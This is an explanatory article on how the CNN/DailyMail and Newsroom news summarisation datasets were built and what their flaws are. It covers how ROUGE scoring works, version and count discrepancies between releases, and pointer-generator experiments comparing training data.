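# CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom: how two news summarisation datasets were built, what is wrong with them, and what they still measure in large language models

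## News summarisation and how ROUGE scores it

CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom are two large collections of English-language news in which each article is paired with a short text that its publisher had already written for readers. Researchers in natural language processing treat these short texts as reference summaries and use the pairs to train and rank summarisation programs. A program receives one article, typically several hundred words long, and returns a few sentences that keep what matters in it. Large language models now do this on request, but research on the problem has grown. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, counted 278 papers on summarisation at six major venues in 2025, up from 110 in 2020.

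A summarisation benchmark needs articles, an existing human-written summary of each to serve as the reference, and a rule for scoring a system's output against that reference. The builders divide the article-summary pairs into a training set, from which a system learns, a small validation set, on which its developers tune it, and a test set, which the developers should keep out of training. For most of the last twenty years the scoring rule has been ROUGE, a family of scores that count the words or word sequences the output and the reference share. *References Matter* (Casola et al., 2025) surveyed summarisation papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found ROUGE in 79% of them, so a published claim of progress on these datasets is usually a claim about shared words.

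### Copying and rewording

An extractive summary copies words, phrases or sentences from the article, while an abstractive summary states the article's content largely in new words. Many summaries do some of each, and *NEWSROOM* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) gives examples of all three kinds. A foxsports.com summary about Texas offering its head coaching job to Charlie Strong is extractive, a time.com summary about the death of the photographer Anton Hammerl in Libya is abstractive, and a mashable.com summary about a climate march falls in between. The paper also provides measures of how much a summary copies from its article.

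Summarisation programs are also either extractive or abstractive. An extractive program is usually a classifier that decides whether to include each sentence of the article. The sentences it selects read well because a journalist wrote them, but it cannot merge two sentences or cut a dull clause from one. An abstractive program writes its own sentences, so it can combine facts from different paragraphs, but it may combine them incorrectly.

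### Earlier datasets, and XSum

In 2001 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a shared evaluation for summarisation systems. *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation* (Harman and Over, 2004) describes the unavoidable variability of human judgments as a critical problem for any such evaluation. DUC made some of that variability visible by having several people summarise the same article. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), which introduced the score, lists three sets of human summaries for DUC 2001, two for 2002 and four for 2003. One of the very short DUC references reads "Floods hit north Mozambique as aid to flooded south continues". Because people wrote these summaries specially for the evaluation, DUC stayed small. Judges rated 149 single-article summaries per system in 2001 and 295 in 2002, enough to compare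 systems but far too few to train a neural network.

Researchers who wanted large datasets used text that already existed. The Gigaword corpus holds nearly 10 million documents from seven newswire sources, but no summaries, so researchers trained systems to produce an article's headline from its first sentence. This task is closer to compressing a sentence than to summarising a story. The New York Times Annotated Corpus includes several hundred thousand summaries of articles from 1987 to 2007. Library scientists wrote them for the archive in a clipped style, with semicolons between items. These summaries tend to copy from the articles.

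CNN/DailyMail, Newsroom and XSum continued this search for ready-made summaries. Later studies often use XSum alongside CNN/DailyMail because the two differ so sharply. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, which is built from BBC news articles. These often open with a single sentence, typically written by the article's own author, that sums up the story. Narayan and colleagues collected 226,711 such articles from 2010 to 2017, removed the opening sentence from each and used it as the reference summary. They assigned 204,045 pairs to training, 11,332 to validation and 11,334 to testing. The articles average 431 words and the references 23. More than a third of the distinct words in the references do not occur in the article, about twice the share in CNN or Daily Mail summaries, so a program that only copies does badly.

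### How ROUGE counts

Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on DUC's scale would take over 3,000 hours of human work. ROUGE, short for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, takes seconds. It starts from n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words: ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Let *c* be the candidate summary (the system's output), *r* the reference summary, and $N_c(g)$ and $N_r(g)$ the number of times an n-gram *g* occurs in each. The number of matches is

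$$M_n=\sum_g \min\big(N_c(g),\,N_r(g)\big)$$

Taking the minimum stops a program from collecting credit by repeating a matching word. Precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that match, recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that match, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$P_n=\frac{M_n}{\sum_g N_c(g)},\qquad R_n=\frac{M_n}{\sum_g N_r(g)},\qquad F1=\frac{2P_nR_n}{P_n+R_n}$$

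ROUGE-L drops the fixed length. It looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of *m* words and a candidate of *k* words,

$$P_L=\frac{LCS(r,c)}{k},\qquad R_L=\frac{LCS(r,c)}{m},\qquad F1=\frac{2P_LR_L}{P_L+R_L}$$

Lin's example shows why a score for word order should allow gaps between matching words. The reference is "police killed the gunman", and the candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares only one word pair with the reference, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L allows gaps, so it also matches "police" in the first candidate and scores it 3/4, compared with 2/4 for the second.

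A slightly longer example shows how to calculate all three scores. The six-word reference is "police arrest two men in Leeds", and the seven-word candidate is "two men arrested in Leeds by police". They share five words, "police", "two", "men", "in" and "Leeds", so precision is 5/7, recall is 5/6 and ROUGE-1 F1 is 10/13, or 0.77. The reference has five word pairs and the candidate has six. They share "two men" and "in Leeds", so precision is 2/6, recall is 2/5 and ROUGE-2 F1 is 4/11, or 0.36. The longest common subsequence is "two men in Leeds", which has four words, so precision is 4/7, recall is 4/6 and ROUGE-L F1 is 8/13, or 0.62. Papers usually multiply these scores by 100.

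That calculation treated "arrest" and "arrested" as different words. A stemmer, which strips word endings, reduces both to "arrest". All six reference words then match, and ROUGE-1 F1 rises to 12/13, or 0.92. ROUGE-2 doesn't change, because "arrest" still has different neighbours in the two sentences. ROUGE-L doesn't change either, because "arrest" is in the wrong position to lengthen the longest common subsequence.

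More candidates for the same reference, again without stemming, show what the counting misses:

| Candidate | True to the reference? | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two men arrested in Leeds by police | yes | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| two men arrest police in Leeds | no | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| police arrest two women in Leeds | no | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| officers in Leeds have detained a pair of men | yes | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

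Both false sentences score higher than both true ones on every measure. The good paraphrase comes last because ROUGE does not count "officers" as a match for "police" or "detained" as a match for "arrest". Researchers have built versions of ROUGE that accept synonyms, using dictionaries or numerical representations of word meaning. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) reports that none of them became widely used.

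Reversals like the one in the second row also occur in real model output. Kryściński and colleagues print a model's summary of a story about Brady Olson, a teacher who tackled a student gunman at a high school in Washington state. According to the summary, Olson opened fire. Every word of that false statement appears in the article's opening lines. A score that counts shared words barely penalises such a sentence, particularly when the reference summary also copies heavily from the article.

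ROUGE gained acceptance because it ranked whole systems much as human judges did on DUC's single-article summaries, with correlations up to 0.99 in the 2002 data. Those correlations use scores averaged over many summaries, so ROUGE can rank systems well and still score individual summaries badly. They also come from early systems, and so provide little evidence of how ROUGE performs when every system writes fluently.

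### One reference, many good summaries

Lin designed ROUGE with several human-written reference summaries in mind. When there are several, the program compares the system's summary with each one and takes the best match, so the summary can resemble any of them. CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom have only one reference per article, so a system loses points if it picks different but equally important facts, or states the same facts in other words.

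Kryściński and colleagues measured how much people differ over what is important in a news article. They asked five people to summarise each of 100 articles and highlight the sentences they had used. The articles averaged 16.6 sentences. On average, at least one of the five chose 5.4 of these, but a majority of three or more agreed on only 0.63. All five agreed on 0.028, or roughly one sentence in every 36 articles. When the researchers repeated the exercise with three questions that each summary had to answer, majority agreement more than doubled, to 1.39 sentences. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from asking for a summary without specifying its reader or purpose, which leaves a single reference summary to reflect one person's guess about both.

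Casola and colleagues tested how human summaries score on ROUGE using SummEval, a set of 100 CNN/DailyMail test articles, each with the publisher's summary and ten more by crowd workers. When they scored each human summary against the others of the same article, ROUGE-L averaged only 28.5 out of 100. Two other collections, one of them from DUC, gave 27.5 and 24.9. A low score by itself therefore doesn't show that a summary is bad, because human summaries get low scores too. Within a single article, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring human summaries were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average, while the outputs of all the tested systems spanned fewer than 20.

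They then tested whether the choice of reference changes how systems rank. For each article they drew one human summary at random as the reference, ranked 20 systems by ROUGE, and repeated the draw 100 times. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average tau was 0.51 for ROUGE-1, 0.56 for ROUGE-2 and 0.62 for ROUGE-L. A tau of 0.51 means about a quarter of pairs of systems swap places when the reference changes, and for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 some pairs of rankings had a negative tau. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words instead of their spelling, reached 0.79 with one reference. ROUGE needed five to ten references per article to be about as stable.

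These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because SummEval has only 100 articles. The CNN/DailyMail test set has more than 11,000, and over that many articles the quirks of individual references largely cancel out. A larger test set does not, however, remove habits that the references share. If a publisher's summaries regularly favour certain kinds of fact, a certain length or a certain amount of copying, they bias the scores in the same direction across the whole test set. The ranking will then be stable but will still reward systems for matching the publisher's house style.

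### Settings and software

Two programs that report "ROUGE-L" can give different scores for the same pair of texts, because they may differ in whether they stem words, whether they remove common words such as "the" and "of" before counting, and how they weight precision against recall. Lin tested both stemming and removing common words. On one DUC task with summaries of several articles at once, removing common words raised ROUGE-1's correlation with human scores from 0.48 to 0.86. Lin's formula for ROUGE-L includes a weight for the balance of precision and recall, and at DUC this weight was so large that only recall counted. Recall alone favours longer summaries. That did limited harm at DUC, where each task set a target length, but those scores cannot be compared with the F1 figures that later papers report.

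A less obvious difference is in how programs score summaries of several sentences. Lin's definition takes each reference sentence in turn, finds its longest common subsequence with every candidate sentence, and counts each reference word that appears in at least one of these subsequences. Suppose the reference sentence is A B C D E and the candidate's sentences are "A C X Y E" and "A B U V W". The first covers A, C and E, the second adds B, and recall is 4/5. A program that reads the candidate as one long string finds at most three words in the right order and reports 3/5. Both programs label the result ROUGE-L, and neither warns the user about the difference.

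*Rogue Scores* (2023), by Max Grusky, first author of the Newsroom paper, reviews more than two thousand publications that use ROUGE. Most left out settings needed to reproduce their scores. Evaluation procedures differed between papers in ways that changed the results, and thousands of papers used unofficial ROUGE packages that produce incorrect scores. Papers rarely cite the software they used, so readers often cannot tell whether a score is correct. These problems matter for CNN/DailyMail because the published margins are small. In 2019 the best models only slightly outscored a program that copies an article's first three sentences. Software differences alone can produce a gap of that size between two papers, so comparisons are safer when one team scored every system with the same program and settings.

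## How CNN/DailyMail was built

CNN/DailyMail began as a reading test for neural networks. A team from Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, and the University of Oxford wanted to train networks to answer questions about a document. This required a very large number of examples, each with a document, a question and the correct answer, but existing collections had only hundreds. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) described a way to make more with little effort. The CNN and Daily Mail websites published each story with a few bullet points that summarised parts of it, and a program could turn a bullet point into a question by blanking out a name.

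### Turning bullet points into questions

Hermann and colleagues collected about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles with their bullet points. Their program turned the bullet points into questions by replacing one named entity (such as a person, place or organisation) at a time with a blank, so a bullet point with three names could give three questions. The two sites together yielded nearly 1.4 million questions.

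One example comes from a Daily Mail story about Jeremy Clarkson, whom the BBC dropped as a presenter after an attack on a producer. The question is "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says", and the answer is Oisin Tymon. The article opens with the news that the producer will not press charges but doesn't name him until the next sentence, so a system has to connect the two sentences.

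Someone who had followed the story could answer that question without the article. For other questions, word statistics alone are enough. The team's examples include "Could Saccharin help beat X?" and "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?", where "cancer" is a good guess for anyone who knows the Daily Mail's health coverage. To block such guesses, the researchers ran a coreference tool, which works out which expressions refer to the same thing, and replaced all mentions of each entity with a numbered marker. Clarkson became ent212, Tymon ent193 and the BBC ent381. The program also shuffled the numbers every time it loaded an example, so a network could not learn that ent212 was a television presenter.

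The researchers left out articles of more than 2,000 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and questions whose answer did not appear in the article. The CNN articles start in April 2007 and the Daily Mail articles in June 2010, and both run to the end of April 2015. The last two months became the validation and test sets:

| Articles | CNN | Daily Mail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (up to February 2015) | 90,266 | 196,961 | 287,227 |
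| Validation (March 2015) | 1,220 | 12,148 | 13,368 |
| Test (April 2015) | 1,093 | 10,397 | 11,490 |

Splitting the articles by month left CNN with 31% of the training set but less than 10% of the test set. CNN's training articles average about 950 a month, while the Daily Mail supplied more than 10,000 in each of the last two months. A score on the combined test set therefore mostly reflects performance on Daily Mail articles. The test articles also cover a single month's news, including Andy Murray's run to the semi-finals of the Miami Open and Manchester United's push for a Champions League place.

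### How much reading the questions required

The best networks in the original paper correctly answered 63.8% of the CNN test questions and 69.0% of the Daily Mail ones. Always choosing the entity that the article mentions most often scored 33.2% and 25.5%. Surprisingly, a simple baseline that lines up the words around the blank with the words around each candidate name scored 50.9% and 55.5%. This was well ahead of a system that parsed sentences to work out who did what to whom (40.2% and 35.5%).

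Hermann and colleagues attribute this partly to wording shared between the question and the article, especially in the Daily Mail. One Daily Mail question was "Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown", and the article said "he is good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson". They also describe the bullet points as abstractive and say that they "do not simply copy sentences from the documents", but later researchers measured heavy copying in them.

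Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, asked how much understanding the questions needed. They built two fairly simple systems. One was a conventional classifier that scored each candidate entity on eight kinds of evidence, such as how often it appears in the article and whether its neighbouring words match those around the blank. It answered 67.9% of the CNN questions and 68.3% of the Daily Mail ones correctly, and on CNN it beat every network in the original paper. Removing the neighbouring-word evidence reduced accuracy the most, from 67.1% to 60.5% on the CNN validation questions. The other system was a simplified version of one of DeepMind's networks, with a different formula for comparing the question with the article. It reached 73.6% on CNN and 76.6% on the Daily Mail.

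The three researchers also read 100 randomly chosen CNN validation questions and sorted them by what a reader would need to do to answer them:

| Type of question | Number | Classifier correct | Network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words around the blank also surround the answer in the article | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| One article sentence paraphrases the question | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clues, such as some shared words | 19 | 14 | 17 |
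| Needs several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Critical coreference error | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

Hermann and colleagues had thought that most questions required information from several sentences. Chen and colleagues found only two that did, so the Clarkson example is not typical. They judged 25 of the questions to be either spoiled by coreference errors or too hard for a person to answer with confidence. DeepMind's own error analysis includes examples of both problems. In a story about the British royal family, the coreference tool gave "Kate Middleton" and "The Duchess of Cambridge" different markers, so a network that chose the right woman under the wrong marker was marked wrong. Another question asked where a car bomb had gone off, and the network chose the province when the expected answer was the city.

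Chen and colleagues concluded that models were unlikely to get the last 20% of questions right, because most of those questions involved faults in how the data had been prepared. In a sample of 100 questions, they considered 75 answerable, though the true share could easily be eight points higher or lower. Their network had already answered 70 of those 75, which left little for a better model to gain.

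These faults came from the markers and the blanks. A summarisation dataset with the real names has neither, but it keeps the articles, the bullet points and the split by month.

### Turning the bullet points into summaries

In *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016), Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues wanted reference summaries longer than the single sentences in Gigaword and DUC. They made a small change to DeepMind's script to restore each story's bullet points to their original order and treated them as one summary, with each bullet point as a sentence. On average, a training article had 766 words in about 30 sentences, and its summary had 53 words in just under four. This conversion relies on a list of highlights reading as a summary, but some lists are incoherent or include facts that the article does not support.

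The longer references exposed repetition as a weakness in the networks of the time. Two of the team's three models sometimes wrote the same phrase or sentence twice in one summary. The third tracked which parts of the article it had already used and repeated itself less. It also had the best scores, including a ROUGE-1 of 35.46.

The team released one version of the data with real names and another with numbered markers in their place, and used the second in its own experiments. Its network chose each word of a summary from a fixed list of at most 60,000 words, and many names in the news are too rare to be on such a list. The marker numbers restarted from zero in each article, so a few hundred markers could stand for every name in the collection. However, the markers made the summaries useless to readers. For a CNN story about a director leaving a superhero film, the reference summary begins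 "@entity5 is no longer set to direct" and ends with the film "currently set for 0000", because the preparation script had also replaced digits with zeros.

Cheng and Lapata (2016), in *Neural Summarization by Extracting Sentences and Words*, adapted the same DeepMind script but used only the Daily Mail. For their extractive system, they needed to know which article sentences belonged in the summary, which the bullet points don't show directly. They wrote rules that compared each sentence with the bullet points by shared words, shared word pairs, named entities and position in the article. They tuned the rules on 9,000 hand-labelled articles, and the resulting labels were right 85% of the time on another 216. They then used the rules to label 200,000 Daily Mail articles. The rules marked about 30% of sentences as worth including, or eight or nine in an average article, compared with three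 or four bullet points.

Nallapati, Zhai and Zhou (2016), in *SummaRuNNer*, produced such labels without hand-labelled articles. Their program started with an empty summary and repeatedly added whichever article sentence most raised its ROUGE score against the reference, until no remaining sentence helped. It then labelled the chosen sentences as correct. With this method, ROUGE is used both to choose the sentences a system learns to select and to score the system's selections.

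By then there were two ways of reporting results, and SummaRuNNer had to use both. To allow comparison with Cheng and Lapata, it reported ROUGE recall on the Daily Mail alone, with summaries cut to 75 or 275 bytes (a byte is roughly one character). To allow comparison with the earlier abstractive models, it reported ROUGE F1 on full summaries for CNN and the Daily Mail together. The length limit alone changes the scores greatly. Cheng and Lapata reported a ROUGE-1 of 22.7 for their sentence extractor at 75 bytes, 42.2 at 275 bytes and 56.0 with no limit.

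See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, went back to the real names because the plain text needed no preparation to disguise them. Their network could write a word from a list of only 50,000 or copy one from the article, so it no longer needed markers to handle rare names. One test article reports that the rugby club Munster has signed the New Zealand international Francis Saili. Their baseline, which could not copy, called Saili Dutch and replaced his surname with a placeholder for unknown words. The copying network got both his nationality and his surname right.

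### Why scores on the two versions cannot be compared

Replacing names with markers changes how many words there are to match. See and colleagues use "The United Nations" as an example of a name that becomes a single marker. Put into a made-up pair of sentences, it shows what happens to ROUGE:

| Version | Reference | Candidate | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | the United Nations condemned the attack | the United Nations criticised the raid | 0.67 | 0.40 |
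| Anonymised | @entity5 condemned the attack | @entity5 criticised the raid | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The candidate summary is equally good in both rows. Getting the name right adds three matching words and two matching word pairs in the plain version, but only one matching word and no pairs in the anonymised version.

Real scores show the same pattern. Lead-3, the baseline that returns an article's first three sentences, scored higher on the plain version than on the anonymised one, by 1.1 points for ROUGE-1, 2.0 for ROUGE-2 and 1.1 for ROUGE-L. See and colleagues suggested that multi-word names might explain the difference, and the larger gap for ROUGE-2 is consistent with that.

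Their best model beat the 2016 abstractive model by 4.07, 3.98 and 3.73 points on the three scores, but the older model had worked on anonymised text, and they could not rescore its test outputs because these were not public. They used the difference between Lead-3's scores on the two versions to gauge how much of the margin came from the change of version, and estimated a true improvement of about 2 points or more. That correction is rough because Lead-3 copies names in full, and a system that mentions fewer names would gain less from the plain text.

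### Counts and version numbers

Two widely used libraries now distribute the plain version: TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models. Both list 287,113 training articles, 114 fewer than DeepMind's total, and the papers in between give other figures:

| Version | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original articles, Hermann and colleagues | 287,227 | 13,368 | 11,490 |
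| First summarisation version, Nallapati and colleagues | 286,817 | 13,368 | 11,487 |
| *SummaRuNNer*, Nallapati and colleagues | 286,722 | 13,362 | 11,480 |
| Plain text, See and colleagues | 287,226 | 13,368 | 11,490 |
| Current downloads, TensorFlow and Hugging Face | 287,113 | 13,368 | 11,490 |

The missing 114 are story files with no article text, as Abigail See (abisee) warns users of the conversion code in *cnn-dailymail*. The separate code for See and colleagues' summarisation model now discards them, and the current downloads leave them out too. Since the validation and test counts stayed the same, all 114 must have been in the training set.

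The smaller figures from 2016 probably have a different cause. DeepMind published a script for collecting the articles, and each team ran it separately. According to the instructions for DeepMind's *rc-data*, the script fetches pages from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old websites, and can continue without pages that may be unavailable. Two teams could therefore run the same script and get slightly different collections. This hardly matters for scores, because the test sets differ by at most ten articles. That could change an average ROUGE score by less than a tenth of a point, while anonymisation changes it by one or two points.

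The versions differ in formatting. In version 1.0.0 the bullet points of a summary run together on one line, and version 2.0.0 puts a line break between them. The line breaks help with scoring, because Lin's ROUGE-L works sentence by sentence. A model trained on references with line breaks also learns to write them. Version 3.0.0 keeps capital letters. See's code had put everything in lower case, which turns "US" into "us", and a model trained on that text learns to write names without capitals.

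Versions 1.0.0 and 2.0.0 on Hugging Face contain the real names, although Hugging Face describes them as anonymised. The loading script, Hugging Face's *cnn dailymail* (2020), builds all three versions from the same plain-text files and keeps the capitals in each. It changes only the line breaks, and because a line break takes up as much room as a space, the three datasets are exactly the same size. A researcher who downloads version 1.0.0 to repeat the anonymised experiments of 2016 will get the wrong data.

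## How Newsroom was built

A model trained on CNN/DailyMail learns the house styles of two publishers. Grusky and colleagues, at Cornell University, wanted summaries from many more. The HTML code behind a news page often includes a short description of the article, which search engines can show under the link in their results and social networks can show when someone shares the article. Journalists and editors write many of these descriptions, so the researchers collected them as reference summaries.

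### From web pages to article-summary pairs

The team chose publishers from rankings of the most visited websites and news sites by Alexa, a company that measured web traffic, and from older lists by Google. They dropped sites such as Reddit that mainly gather other people's work, sites mainly in languages other than English, and publishers with few or no descriptions. That left 38 publishers, from *The Economist* to the celebrity site TMZ. According to *Searching for Effective Neural Extractive Summarization* (2019), the *New York Times* alone supplies 15% of the training pairs, and the seven largest publishers supply 54%.

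The pages came from the Internet Archive, a non-profit that saves copies of websites. The researchers crawled more than 100 million pages, dated 1998 to 2017, in two ways. They searched the archive for addresses that matched the pattern of a publisher's articles, and they retrieved the articles listed on old copies of each publisher's home page, using at least one copy for every day available. An address pattern is only a rough guide to content, because a photo gallery or live blog can have the same kind of address as a news report.

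One article often has several web addresses that differ only in details, such as a tracking code at the end. The team merged these and kept the earliest saved copy, because publishers sometimes rewrite an article without updating its description. However, the earliest copy of a breaking story may be only a few lines long. Merging by address also doesn't remove duplicates when several publishers print the same news agency report on their own sites.

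The researchers extracted each article's text with Readability, a program that guesses from a page's code which part is the main text. They then deleted paragraphs of fewer than five words to remove leftover advertising and picture captions. This rule leaves longer captions in and deletes genuine short paragraphs, such as brief quotations. The researchers discarded an article only if Readability found no text, so an article with only two recovered sentences could stay.

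A page can hold several descriptions, in fields with different names. When they differed, the researchers took the first one available in the order *og:description*, *twitter:description*, *description*. The first two are for social networks and the third is for search engines. The order does not depend on quality, so the dataset gets a slogan for the whole site if that is in the social field, even when the search field holds a careful summary. Kryściński and colleagues print a Newsroom reference summary that is only an invitation to get the latest headlines from the *Washington Post*.

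The last step was meant to remove descriptions generated by software. Many publishers' systems automatically fill the description field with the article's first sentence, first paragraph or a set number of opening words. The team therefore removed pairs in which a large amount of the description matched the article exactly, though the paper gives no cut-off. This filter can miss an automatic description if the software changed some of the text while copying it. It can also remove a description by an editor who chose to reuse a good sentence from the article. Plenty of largely copied summaries remain in the dataset.

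### Size and split

About one crawled page in 75 ended up in the dataset, which has 1,321,995 article-summary pairs. The articles average 658.6 words and the summaries 26.7, about half the length of a CNN/DailyMail summary. The texts contain 6.9 million different words, but only 784,884 occur ten times or more. The rest include rare names, which made copying useful to models trained on CNN/DailyMail.

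Grusky and colleagues describe the split as 76% for training and 8% for each of the other three portions. The exact counts are slightly different:

| Portion | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 995,041 | 75.3% |
| Validation | 108,837 | 8.2% |
| Released test | 108,862 | 8.2% |
| Unreleased test | 109,255 | 8.3% |

A hash function assigned each article to a portion of the dataset by turning its web address into a number that looks random but is always the same for that address. Anyone who repeats the procedure therefore gets the same split. Because the numbers look random, every portion mixes all the publishers and years, whereas the CNN/DailyMail test set covers a single month. However, two publishers' reports of the same event can end up in different portions, so a model may have trained on an article very similar to one in the test set.

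The researchers withheld the last portion so that they could score systems on articles no one else had. In their experiments, each system's ROUGE scores on the withheld portion and the released test set differed by at most 0.15 points, as expected from a random split. The withheld portion could therefore be used to check whether later models have seen the released test set.

### Getting the data

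The smaller of Newsroom's two available forms is a list of Internet Archive addresses, with scripts that download the pages and extract the text. Dahan and Stanovsky (2024), in *The State and Fate of Summarization Datasets*, surveyed 133 datasets and found a trend towards distributing addresses instead of text, which they link to growing concern about copyright. They warn that a web page can change between downloads. Newsroom's archived copies reduce that risk because they stay fixed.

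In *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Shi and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to rebuild the dataset with the scripts. They report 2,488 fewer pairs than the official release, a loss of only 0.2%, and don't give a cause. Their average lengths are about 17% higher for articles and 16% higher for summaries, probably because they counted punctuation marks as words.

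The same attempt could be harder now. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that some large publishers, including the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the owner of *USA Today*, have blocked the archive because they worry that AI developers will use its copies as training data. Blocking new copies does not by itself remove the old ones that Newsroom depends on. But the three newspapers supply about a quarter of Newsroom's training pairs, so the list of addresses would lose much of its value if their old pages became unavailable too.

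Newsroom's other form is the complete text. TensorFlow's library cannot download it automatically, so TensorFlow users have to register on the project's website, download the three released portions and put them in a folder by hand. A dataset catalogue lists Grusky and colleagues' licence as a custom licence for non-commercial use.

### One kind of network, three training sets

To find out whether the new data made better summarisers, Grusky and colleagues trained the same kind of network on different collections. They chose the pointer-generator, the copying network of See and colleagues. If *p* is the weight that the network gives to generating a word from its fixed list instead of copying one from the article, the probability of the next word being *w* is

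$$P(w)=p\,P_{\text{list}}(w)+(1-p)\sum_{i:\,a_i=w}\alpha_i$$

Here $P_{\text{list}}(w)$ is the probability of choosing *w* from the list, $a_i$ is the article's *i*-th word, and $\alpha_i$ is the network's attention to that word. Suppose the surname "Saili" is not on the list but occurs twice in the article, with attention of 0.5 and 0.2. If *p* is 0.3, the probability of "Saili" is (1 − 0.3) × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.49, even though the network could not have chosen it from the list. The network learns to set *p* together with its other parameters, and calculates a new value for each word it writes.

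Copying words from the article mattered a great deal on Newsroom. The pointer-generator, which can copy, reached a ROUGE-1 of 26.0 on the released test set after training on the whole training set. A different network that could not copy reached only 5.9 with the same training data.

The team trained three pointer-generators: Pointer-C on CNN/DailyMail, Pointer-N on all of Newsroom's training set, and Pointer-S on a random sample of Newsroom as large as the CNN/DailyMail training set. Newsroom has about 3.5 times as many training examples as CNN/DailyMail, so a gap between Pointer-C and Pointer-N could come from the amount of data or the kind. A gap between Pointer-C and Pointer-S points to the kind of data, since both had the same number of examples, while a gap between Pointer-S and Pointer-N points to the amount.

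Each cell gives ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L:

| Test set | Pointer-C | Pointer-S | Pointer-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom (released) | 20.3 / 7.3 / 17.3 | 24.5 / 12.6 / 20.3 | 26.0 / 13.3 / 22.4 |
| DUC 2003 and 2004 | 12.4 / 2.9 / 10.7 | 15.1 / 4.6 / 12.4 | 17.3 / 5.0 / 14.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 32.5 / 11.9 / 29.0 | 34.3 / 13.8 / 28.4 | 31.6 / 11.7 / 27.2 |

On Newsroom's own test set, switching the training data from CNN/DailyMail to Newsroom raised ROUGE-1 by 4.3 points, and adding about 700,000 examples raised it by another 1.5. This was expected, because a model usually does best on text like its training text. DUC is a fairer test because none of the three models had trained on it, and there the gains were 2.7 and 2.2 points. Length may explain some of the gains on DUC, because its reference summaries are very short and a model that has learned to write long CNN/DailyMail summaries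 loses precision against them.

Pointer-S had never trained on CNN/DailyMail, yet it beat Pointer-C there on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 (last row) and lost by only half a point on ROUGE-L. Grusky and colleagues take this as a sign that training on Newsroom helps a model write other kinds of news summary. But variety alone doesn't explain why Pointer-N scored 2.7 ROUGE-1 points lower than Pointer-S.

Pointer-C was also a weak baseline. See and colleagues' best model, with the same design and training data, had scored 39.5 on ROUGE-1, seven points more than Pointer-C. Shi and colleagues reimplemented the design and got 38.6. Differences in text preparation and ROUGE settings may account for part of the gap, but a better-trained Pointer-C would probably have beaten Pointer-S on CNN/DailyMail. The experiment gives good evidence that Newsroom's training data suit Newsroom and DUC, but little evidence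 that they can replace CNN/DailyMail's training data on the CNN/DailyMail test set.

### Is a page description a summary?

Grusky and colleagues say that people wrote the descriptions "for common readers, and with the explicit purpose of summarization". They contrast them with the substitutes for summaries that earlier researchers had used, such as headlines, joined-up bullet points and librarians' archive notes. On this view, Newsroom records the varied ways newsrooms summarise their work.

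Advice from the period of the crawl partly supports them. In *Improve snippets with a meta description makeover*, Krishnan (2007) wrote for Google's search team that every page should have its own informative description, and that this was easy for news sites because people already wrote each article by hand. Publishers had a practical reason to be accurate, since a misleading description brings visitors who leave at once. But the post begins with how descriptions affect clicks, and suggests adding the author's name or the date, which a news summary would not need.

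Descriptions have the same two purposes in Google's current guidance. *Control your snippets in search results* defines a description as a short, relevant summary and then compares it to a pitch. One recommended description, for a story about an elderly man who steals a small town's presents, mentions the theft but not the man's name, and ends with an invitation to stay tuned for live updates.

Descriptions written for social media may be more like advertising, and Newsroom takes the fields written for social media first. *News Article Teaser Tweets and How to Generate Them* (2018) studies the posts publishers use to promote their articles, and defines a teaser as a mixture of article content and elements that arouse curiosity. One of its examples is "In a 'bona fide' relationship?", from which a reader learns almost nothing about what happened. These posts differ from the descriptions in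 a page's code, but they have the same publishers and much the same audience. If a reference summary is a teaser, a good summary that states the news plainly will get a low ROUGE score.

Dahan and Stanovsky agree with the objectors. They class Newsroom's descriptions as "distant" supervision, their term for existing texts that the writers did not intend as summaries. They put 43% of the datasets they surveyed in this group. They class CNN and Daily Mail bullet points as "natural" summaries. The distinction makes sense because readers see the bullet points after opening the article, so the publisher gains less by holding back the main fact.

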